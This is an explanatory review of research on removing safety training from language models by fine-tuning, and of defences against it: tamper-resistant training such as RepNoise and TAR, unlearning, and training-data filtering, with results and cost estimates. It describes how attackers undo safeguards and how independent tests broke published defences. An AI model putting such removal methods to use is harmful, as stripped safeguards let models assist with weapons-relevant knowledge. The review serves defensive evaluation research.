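Fine-tuning on ten examples weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, more than that of the open-weight Llama-2. The 2026 Report cites the 2023 study to support its statement that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, but the study's results don't show that the closed model resisted fine-tuning any better. A policy brief on the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

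*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* acknowledges that closed models have the same problem but says removing safety training is "far cheaper" when the weights are public. If this refers to price, it is doubtful, because the 20-cent result came from OpenAI's own service. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by contrast, argues that restricting open weights does not address the more fundamental weakness.

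A company can take more precautions when fine-tuning takes place on its own servers. In 2023, OpenAI's screening let through all 100 of the harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted, but GPT-4 gave every one the highest harm score when they asked it to grade them, so better screening was already possible. A company can also mix safety examples into a customer's data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the data consisted of everyday instructions, which contain nothing harmful for a screen to catch, adding 500 safety examples cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%. In both cases the rate stayed above its level before fine-tuning, and a developer cannot make someone who has downloaded the weights take these precautions.

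## Tests of tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to build tamper resistance into a model's weights before release. Several of the best-known methods looked strong in their designers' tests but much weaker when other researchers tested them.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out one of the basic ideas. Ordinary safety training changes how a model behaves now. They wanted to change how it would behave after someone had fine-tuned it for a harmful task, so that an attacker would gain nothing by starting from the released weights. They defined the gain as:

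gain = best score starting from the released weights − best score starting from random weights

Both scores are for the harmful task, and the attacker has the same number of examples and the same range of fine-tuning methods in each case. If an attacker with 100 examples reaches 85% accuracy starting from the released model and 60% starting from a model with random weights, the gain is 25 points. An ideal self-destructing model would reduce the gain to zero for harmful tasks and leave it unchanged for useful ones.

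The training has two loops. In the inner loop, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. In the outer loop, the developer measures the copy's performance on that task and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective. Each adjustment also rewards good performance on a task the developer wants to keep, because otherwise the easiest way to stop the attack would be to make the model useless. After many rounds, harmful fine-tuning should make little progress from the resulting weights. This is a form of meta-learning, which is training that shapes how a model will learn later.

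Henderson and colleagues tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies with all the pronouns replaced by "they". They wanted the model to keep identifying each person's profession but to give an attacker no help in training it to identify gender. An attacker who tried 50 fine-tuning runs identified gender about as well as one who started from random weights. The method achieved this by simulating only 16 steps of fine-tuning, although the attacker could take up to 1,000. An older method, which removed gender information without simulating an attacker, made no visible difference.

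Classifying biographies is very different from stopping a chatbot from helping with a pathogen, and Henderson and colleagues said their method needed testing on larger models and more tasks. They also noted that the developer has to know the harmful task in advance and collect data on it.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to destroy the harmful information itself. As a language model reads text, each layer turns it into a set of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer uses. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the aims of their method, RepNoise, which are to make the model worse at predicting harmful text, preserve its performance on harmless tasks, and push its representations of harmful text towards random noise. If those representations carried no information, fine-tuning would have nothing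 to recover.

The designers tested this defence on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but the designers acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break the defence.

### TAR and its first results

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, combined the two ideas in a method called TAR, for tampering attack resistance. When the aim is to suppress dangerous knowledge, the first stage scrambles the model's representations of harmful text, much as RepNoise does. The second stage trains the model against simulated attackers. Its objective is:

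minimise over θ: λ₁ × average of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attacker fine-tunes them. The average is over a set of these attackers. The first loss, L₁, is low when the model still does badly on the harmful subject after the attack. The second, L₂, is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and its representations of that text have barely changed. The two λs set how much each loss counts. The developer looks for weights that keep ordinary performance high and keep performance on the harmful subject low, even after simulated fine-tuning.

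In each round, the developer fine-tunes copies of the model for 64 steps, measures L₁ on those copies, and updates the original weights. Calculating exactly how a small change in the original weights would alter the result of all 64 steps would take a great deal of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat each attack as adding a fixed amount to the weights. They compute the correction at the end of the attack and apply it to the original weights.

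To make the attacked model perform badly, TAR trains for high entropy, meaning that the model should spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. Henderson and colleagues had instead made the attacker's loss as large as possible. With a large language model, this made the loss rise sharply for the first few steps of fine-tuning and then fall again, so the attacker soon recovered.

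Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for expert knowledge relevant to weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. They averaged the post-attack scores over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best rival after attack | General knowledge without and with TAR |
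|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

On these figures, TAR is far better than its rivals. The best rival also lowered the biosecurity score to about 30% before the attacks, but the attacks restored most of the knowledge. However, TAR reduced general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points.

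TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary one. TAR also reduced the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### What changed when other researchers ran the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the RepNoise and TAR models that the designers had released. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which both design teams had said they were defending against. They varied details that shouldn't matter much if a defence is sound, such as the random order of the training examples, the training software, some of its settings and the format of the test questions.

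RepNoise's designers had always presented the examples in the same order, so their tests had no randomness. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack intensities, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the original Llama-2.

TAR's results changed in a similar way. Its designers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the undefended model. The designers' figures fell within the range of the new runs, so nothing suggests they misreported anything. They had not run the attacks often enough to see how much the results varied.

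An attacker can make many attempts and keep the best. If an attack works one time in five, somebody who tries it ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of at least one success. An average over runs hides this, and so does an average over attacks. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined listed 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations of one procedure on one dataset. The most effective type accounted for only two. Resisting the other 26 is of limited comfort when the attacker can choose. (The current version lists 26 attacks and claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where the earlier one claimed up to 5,000.)

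The format of the questions also affected the results. TAR's first biosecurity model scored about 25% in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. The designers found that biology material had contaminated the data they used to preserve ordinary abilities, and their corrected model no longer had this weakness.

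But the corrected model often gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, and 21.1% on a programming test, compared with 54.7%. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, answering 32.2% of those in one collection, up from 22.2%. The general-knowledge exam in the original paper had shown a much smaller loss, presumably because picking one of four letters takes less fluency than writing out a solution.

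TAR still offered some protection by making fine-tuning less dependable. Several of the original attacks gave erratic results and sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues suspect that this came from disruption in the first few steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected the earlier loss function for much the same problem, and an attacker who understood the problem could plan around it.

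It seems that a defence looks stronger than it is when only its designers have attacked it, even if they were careful. Whenever Tamirisa and colleagues found an attack that broke an intermediate version of TAR, they added it to their tests. This is good practice, but it means they had already adapted the finished defence to many of the attacks they tested it against. Qi and colleagues recall a precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. For a decade, leading conferences have published defences that others then broke with small changes to the attack.

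### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

RepNoise and TAR were meant to remove harmful information. Qi and colleagues proposed checking this by fine-tuning the models on material that doesn't contain the information, which should not bring it back if it is gone. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. For TAR, training on biology texts that the method was designed to leave alone largely restored the biosecurity score.

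The TAR result is a little less clear than the other, because WMDP tests expert knowledge close to the dangerous subject, and further training on biology texts might teach a model some of the answers.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They gave the attacker some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then tested the model on others that could not be guessed from the first group. Fine-tuning on the first group recovered 88% of the model's original accuracy on the second, so the model must have kept most of that knowledge after unlearning.

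They also found that tests can overstate how robust unlearning is. It may look more robust when researchers try to remove facts they taught the model by fine-tuning than when they try to remove what it learned in pretraining. Dangerous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining, so the second kind of test is the relevant one.

According to Qi and colleagues, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reported similar findings for other unlearning methods at about the same time. Three people worked on both studies, so they are not wholly independent. The results also fit the toy models of Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning put a thin wrapper around an old ability.

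In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of unlearning methods among these studies. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to restore it with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table shows the best-performing version of each method. The first three columns are scores on WMDP's biology questions.

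| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Random misdirection with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
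| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PullBack and project | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Tampering brought seven of the eight models back to at least 57%, though someone who tested them only with prompts would conclude that most of the unlearning had worked.

TAR is the exception, but its conversation score is dismal. Che and colleagues combine the two considerations in one figure:

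unlearning score = (fall in biology score − fall in general usefulness) ÷ (original biology score − score from guessing)

General usefulness is half conversation score and half results from two exams. Representation rerouting cut the biology score by 44 points and usefulness by about 1, so it scores (44 − 1) ÷ 45 ≈ 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. TAR cut the biology score by 42 points and usefulness by 38, so it scores (42 − 38) ÷ 45 ≈ 0.09. Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness "unremarkable" because a model that can barely hold a conversation has little left for an attacker to recover.

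TAR withstood the attacks by Che and colleagues, who fine-tuned for at most 16 steps, whereas Qi and colleagues, who went up to 1,000, had broken it. Together, the results suggest that TAR slows an attacker down by raising the number of steps needed from a handful to something in the hundreds.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could help evaluators of closed models. Evaluators can't try every prompt, so a search for jailbreaks shows only a model's minimum vulnerability. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. This held for 60 of the 65 when the comparison was with secret prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute contributed. Fine-tuning could therefore give a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might extract, though all the models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and others may behave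 differently.

### How general the "fewer than 100 examples" figure is

Bengio wrote in the Key Update that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques, citing six works. Three are by Deeb and Roger, Łucki and colleagues, and Che and colleagues. The others are a survey of harmful fine-tuning, a paper on what unlearning means for policy, and a study of how models relearn.

The figure doesn't exactly match the main result of Che and colleagues, whose fine-tuning attacks used up to 128 examples. They do report a result with fewer than 100 examples, in which a single weight update using 64 examples raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. For a method that had cut the score from 70% to 26%, regaining 25 points would undo a little over half of the unlearning.

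The sentence also covers more techniques than this evidence does. Bengio's cited examples of unlearning include self-destructing models, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise fits the description. TAR does not fit it well, because it resisted attacks of this size in the tests by Che and colleagues. Qi and colleagues did break TAR, but their study used far more training and is not among the six. The experiment on self-destructing models was too small to settle whether they fit.

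Several dozen examples seem to be enough to undo a large part of most unlearning in a model of about eight billion weights, as measured by multiple-choice questions. This number shouldn't be taken as a threshold, and it does not apply to data filtering.

### Results from 2026

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the testing problem in *TamperBench* by attacking every model in the same way. They tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights, five of which had extra defences. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's exam score by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search could produce models that refused nothing but were too damaged to be of much use, including one whose exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

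Each answer to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model trained with it scored about 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with 45% for the same model without TAR.

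Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. No defence both withstood all the attacks and left the model useful. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

The defences did better against a weaker attack that used less training and only 2% harmful data. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. That attack is closer to the threat several designers had in mind, such as a customer of a fine-tuning service who slips a few harmful examples into a large dataset. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to limit the training or the share of harmful data.

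These results concern refusals, and Hossain and colleagues did not test methods meant to leave a model without knowledge of a subject. On tamper resistance in general, they cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When a second party tests the methods, the best resist several hundred steps. Filtering the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), appears to have worked considerably better than any method that developers apply to a finished model.

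Other recent work questions what the tests should measure. *TamperTest* tracks a model throughout fine-tuning, rather than only at the start and end as most evaluations do, so it can show how quickly a safeguard fails. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, because people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal representations with much less effort than changing its weights.

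### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

The designers of these defences could reply that they never promised to make removal impossible. Henderson and colleagues wanted to make attacks hard enough that starting from scratch looked more attractive, and saw their method as one layer among several. Qi and colleagues partly agree. They compare the problem to rating safes, where one certificate means only that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Such a rating is useful as long as nobody takes it to mean that the safe can't be opened. Even a weak defence might stop well-meaning users from accidentally eroding a model's safety training.

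This seems right in principle, but the costs so far are tiny. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $200 for a model of roughly seven billion weights. At that rate, the several hundred steps that the best other defences withstand would cost around $10.

The post adds that any barrier of this kind shrinks as computing gets cheaper. It uses two rates of decline, 1.4-fold a year for hardware alone and 4.2-fold with better algorithms included. For a safeguard to still cost $10,000 to break in three years, it would have to cost 10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000 to break today at the slower rate, or 10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $741,000 at the faster one. The faster rate may be too pessimistic, because it is based on how quickly algorithms have reduced the cost of training a model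 to a given level, and the cost of breaking a safeguard may not fall as fast. It is also unclear how that cost grows with model size. Still, even at the slower rate, a safeguard would have to be more than 100 times as expensive to break as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

Another difficulty is that only the first attacker has to remove the safeguard, since others can download the modified model. Making removal take more resources therefore protects best when no one who might want to remove the safeguard and share the model has enough of them, which is a much harder standard to meet than deterring a typical user.

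## Experiments with filtering the training data

RepNoise, TAR and the other unlearning methods start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Data filtering instead removes material about it from the training data, and the later editions base their most hopeful claim about open weights on one study of this approach. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues asked whether a model trained on very little text about biological threats would still lack that knowledge after someone tried to add it through further training.

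Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, which makes the fully open Pythia models, or at the UK AI Security Institute, which houses the report's secretariat. Casper also helped write those later editions, so they were partly citing his work.

### Training models from scratch

The researchers trained several models with about 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from English web pages. The last 50 billion included more scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles, and questions with answers. The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered text. For the others, they removed material related to biological threats and repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the total the same. Any gap in knowledge should therefore come from the missing documents and not from less training.

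Experiments like these are expensive. Each run took 128 data-centre chips about five days, and the computing contract for all the training cost $476,000.

The models had modest capabilities even for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored above 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and they did not train any of the models to chat. On a harder subset of these questions, the unfiltered model scored 43%, compared with 65% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

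### How the filter chose documents

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any training document that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. Another language model had picked these terms out of about 15,000 scientific papers on subjects relevant to biological threats. The researchers kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in a larger set of biology papers. This stage flagged 8.4% of the web pages, or about 35 million documents out of 410 million.

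In the second stage, a small classifier estimated the probability that each flagged document was relevant to biological threats and discarded any document that scored above about 1%. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and discarded everything the list had flagged.

In a test on documents with known labels, the list on its own flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The harmless share was probably higher on the open web, where relevant documents are much rarer than in the test. When the researchers had the classifier discard only documents it rated at least 50% likely to be relevant, it removed 0.9% of the web pages instead of 8.4%.

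A random sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies", and a page about public health could easily contain two such terms. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much, and they think building better classifiers is a tractable engineering problem.

Filtering added less than 1% to the arithmetic operations needed to train a model, but about 18% to the chip time. The filtering run took 80 chips about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600 chip-hours. A developer can use the same filtered data for many models, which lowers the added chip time per model.

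### What the filtered models knew

Always choosing the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers gave three other language models the answer choices without the questions, and all three chose correctly for 405 of the 1,273 questions. They removed those questions and kept the other 868 as a harder multiple-choice test.

They also ran a second test, called a cloze test, in which the model never sees the four options side by side. It reads the question, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds each answer:

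score(answer) = (1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by n keeps a long answer from scoring lower just because of its length. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Since the model cannot compare the options, it has less opportunity to identify the one that differs from the rest.

The table shows the results before anyone tampered with the models. "List" means the researchers discarded everything the list flagged, and "list and classifier" means they used both stages. The last column averages four tests of general ability, including MMLU.

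| Filter on web pages | Filter on final 50 billion tokens | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

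The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze test. On the multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered ones scored between 9 and 12 points above it, so filtering removed only about a third to a half of the advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models pick up general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. That seems likely, because other models could answer many of the original questions blind, but some real knowledge may also have got through the filter.

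The experiments ruled out one other explanation for the gap, that the filtered models were less used to the multiple-choice format. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each, so the gap stayed the same.

The tests found no serious loss of ability outside biology. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and the four-test average rose in three of the four filtered models. That rise is not good evidence that filtering helps, because most of it came from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, on which scores varied by seven points.

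### How much fine-tuning the models withstood

At this point filtering had no clear advantage over methods applied to a finished model. The researchers compared it with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text and which Che and colleagues call "representation rerouting" in their comparison. They tested circuit breaking both alone and combined with latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal signals to provoke bad behaviour and train it to behave well anyway. Both versions did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the cloze test.

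The difference appeared under fine-tuning, which the filtered models resisted better than the others. The researchers trained each model for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, or two passes through roughly 150 million tokens of scientific papers about biothreat-related subjects. The test was demanding because the papers included ones from which WMDP's makers had written the questions. None of the ten earlier studies that the paper lists for comparison had fine-tuned for as many steps or on as many examples.

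In a second, perhaps more revealing experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the models' knowledge came back, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Qi and colleagues had proposed this test to check whether a method removes information or only hides it, and RepNoise and TAR had failed it. The results suggest that the filtered models lacked information that circuit breaking had only hidden in the others.

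Filtering was not the best defence against every attack. When the researchers disturbed the models' internal signals directly, filtering protected surprisingly poorly on the multiple-choice test, though not on the cloze test. Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when a prompt included several worked examples. Models with both defences resisted the widest range of attacks.

The researchers also tested whether adding false information to the training data would work better than filtering alone. They had a language model rewrite the biothreat papers with incorrect facts, then mixed the rewritten papers into the training data. This gave no convincing improvement and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

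All these results call for caution because the people who attacked the filtered models had also built them, and TAR also looked strong until another group tested it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that different attacks might well extract more. But they published the models, so anyone can attack them. The defence also has no delicate training procedure for an attacker to disrupt, because a filtered model is trained in the ordinary way on data with some material removed.

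### What "10 times more effectively" refers to

According to the 2026 Report, filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning "10 times more effectively than defences added after training". The source for this figure is *Deep Ignorance*, which claims an improvement of "over an order of magnitude" in how much fine-tuning a model withstands, measured in steps or tokens. The figure does not mean that attacks succeed a tenth as often, or that a successful attack does a tenth of the harm.

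The paper gives no exact ratio, but it reports that earlier defences fail within several hundred steps or fewer. If a defence lasted 500 steps, 10,000 steps would be 20 times as many; if it lasted 1,000, the ratio would be 10. The ratio also depends on how high a score counts as failure, because a model that slowly relearns a subject has no obvious moment of failure.

The researchers compared filtering with two versions of circuit breaking. They left out TAR because it was expensive and difficult to train, and because earlier tests had found that it damaged models' fluency and often failed anyway. This was reasonable, since a defence that ruins a model is not a practical alternative. But the comparison covers only two related methods, in one subject, on models of one size, while the phrase "defences added after training" suggests that it covers all such defences.

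"Prevent" is also too strong. Filtering makes fine-tuning take longer to teach the missing subject, but it doesn't stop anyone from fine-tuning the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* words the finding more carefully, saying that a filtered model is "over 10x more resistant" to learning these capabilities through fine-tuning. That wording would serve readers of the 2026 Report better. However, the Consensus is not additional evidence for the finding, because both documents rely on the same experiment.

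### What 10,000 steps cost an attacker

Ten times a small number can still be small. A standard estimate of the computing needed for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Each token takes about two operations per weight to run through the model and about four more to work out the corrections. The models had 6.86 billion weights and the attack used 305 million tokens, so:

6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

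During the original training, each chip managed about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, the attack would take one chip about 6.25 hours. In practice, the researchers' attacks were less efficient and took about 17 hours on two chips, equivalent to about a day and a half on one. Training the model took 15,600 chip-hours, and the longest attack in the study used about 0.2% of that.

The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. If the same text were enough to teach a larger model, with 70 billion weights, the attack would take about ten times as many operations, which a small company could still manage.

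O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get. Unlike someone who only wants to undo refusal training, an attacker with a filtered model has to supply the missing knowledge, which means finding it, judging what is correct and assembling enough of it. They suggest that a suitable dataset might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert effort. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Really dangerous material could be harder to put together than the fairly harmless papers O'Brien and colleagues used.

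This argument is plausible, but it has much less evidence than the fine-tuning results. The $200,000 covered test questions as well as documents, and WMDP also includes chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers did not measure how an attacker's success changes with data quality, and they say this relationship is not well understood. If the argument is right, filtering protects best against people who lack expertise, who are also the people a knowledgeable chatbot would help most. It would protect less against a well-funded group with its own biologists.

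### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

That matters more as people connect models to search engines and document collections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences currently available. But it notes the same limitation with information that reaches a model through retrieval or other tools, so it recommends several layers of defence.

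Adding circuit breaking helped because it impaired the models' ability to use a supplied abstract, even when it contained the answer. But no model in the study resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied text, whatever its defences.

How serious this is depends on how much the model helps. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model probably offers limited extra help with a document that someone could find with a search engine and read themselves. It could help more when the document is hard to understand, since explaining difficult text is one of the things language models do best. The same property could be useful in a closed model, which a company could train without the sensitive material and then connect to a library restricted to verified researchers.

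### Fields of knowledge and ways of behaving

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *Second Key Update* that filtering may work less well against simple behaviour, such as producing offensive text. They cite Li, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg's *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) for this view, which the biology results alone would not suggest.

Li and colleagues, and separately Maini and colleagues in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), trained language models on data with toxic or otherwise harmful text removed. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than models trained on the harmful text. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

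The *Deep Ignorance* team tested this on two of Maini's models, each with 1.7 billion weights. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on harmful requests with compliant answers, then graded each on 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of compliance. The team warns against assuming the same holds for large models, but these results contrast sharply with its own biology results.

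Their explanation is that filtering works on precise knowledge found in only a small share of the training documents. A model cannot work out the properties of a particular virus from cookery blogs and court judgements. Being rude or willing to comply with a request takes no special facts, so a model that already has the necessary words can learn either behaviour from a few examples. If this is right, filtering cannot replace refusal training, and removing harmful requests from the data will do little to stop a model from complying with them.

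A narrow scientific subject may be hard to filter for a related reason. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied open-weight biology models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences much as language models learn from text. Casper and colleagues cite the work as evidence that filtering out niche scientific topics, unlike filtering out a whole field, does not build durable safeguards. The 2026 Report cites it and the study by Li and colleagues for a similar contrast between broad domains of knowledge and narrower behaviours.

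One plausible reason is that a model that has learned a lot about neighbouring topics needs little help to fill in a small gap. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* left a much larger gap, since it discarded much ordinary virology and immunology along with the sensitive material. Its breadth may be part of why it worked. If so, a more precise filter would spare more useful science but might leave enough for a model to quickly learn what was removed.

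### Why hacking skills are hard to filter out

Cybersecurity is a poor fit for the conditions under which filtering works. To repair a flaw in a program, a security engineer has to find it and understand how someone could exploit it, and an attacker needs to do the same. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are so closely intertwined with beneficial ones.

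Much of the skill also comes from material that nobody would think of removing. A developer could discard every tutorial on breaking into computers, and the model would still learn from ordinary code and manuals how memory works, how programs handle input and what common mistakes look like. A model that reasons well about programs could probably work out much of the rest. Removing the code would work better, but it would remove one of the main reasons people use these models. Bengio and colleagues give coding as their example of the conflict between safety and commercial aims.

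The same problem may eventually affect biology. Language models can sometimes combine hints from many training documents to infer facts that no single document states. Casper and colleagues therefore ask whether unsafe abilities could emerge from documents that a filter has correctly approved. Researchers do not yet have a theory that predicts which training material produces which ability, so a developer has to train the model to find out what it can do.

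### Lost knowledge, missed documents and larger models

The 2026 Report warns that filtering may also affect beneficial capabilities. This is consistent with the paper's finding of no loss in unrelated abilities, because some beneficial capabilities depend on the filtered material. A model trained on little text about dangerous viruses will be less useful to someone developing a vaccine against one. The standard exams would hardly detect this loss, and the researchers accept that removing so much text could change a model in ways that such tests miss.

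Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful. *Deep Ignorance* avoided the question by using an existing set of test questions as its target, which is sensible in an experiment. A company preparing a real release would have to define harmful content itself, and would need labelled examples of that content before it could build a filter.

Mistakes in filtering also take longer to find and fix. A developer can test a refusal-trained model, find a weakness and train it again within days. An error in the filtered data may show up only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it may mean starting over. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies would do that because a filter had missed some documents.

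The study's models were trained only on English text. Developers of leading models also train them on images and on dozens of languages, and a list of English terms would miss a paper in Chinese or a photographed page. It is also unclear whether a filter that misses 2% of the relevant documents is good enough for a larger model. Larger models tend to learn more from each document, so they might learn a fair amount from the missed documents even if a small model would learn almost nothing. Casper and colleagues therefore ask whether larger models would need increasingly thorough filtering.

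Other work supports the basic finding for biology. Lee and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions with models of up to 500 million weights, though they tested only 500 steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that filtering substantially reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks. Several leading developers have said they filter their data too, but according to *Deep Ignorance*, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. The evidence from large released models is therefore thin, and Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in one of them, gpt-oss.

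## Tests of what models can do once safeguards are gone

OpenAI tests its models on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which its expert baseline is about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. That score reflected the model's refusals, which people can remove, rather than the model's knowledge. After OpenAI trained a copy to comply and gave it extra practice in biology, the copy beat the expert baseline.

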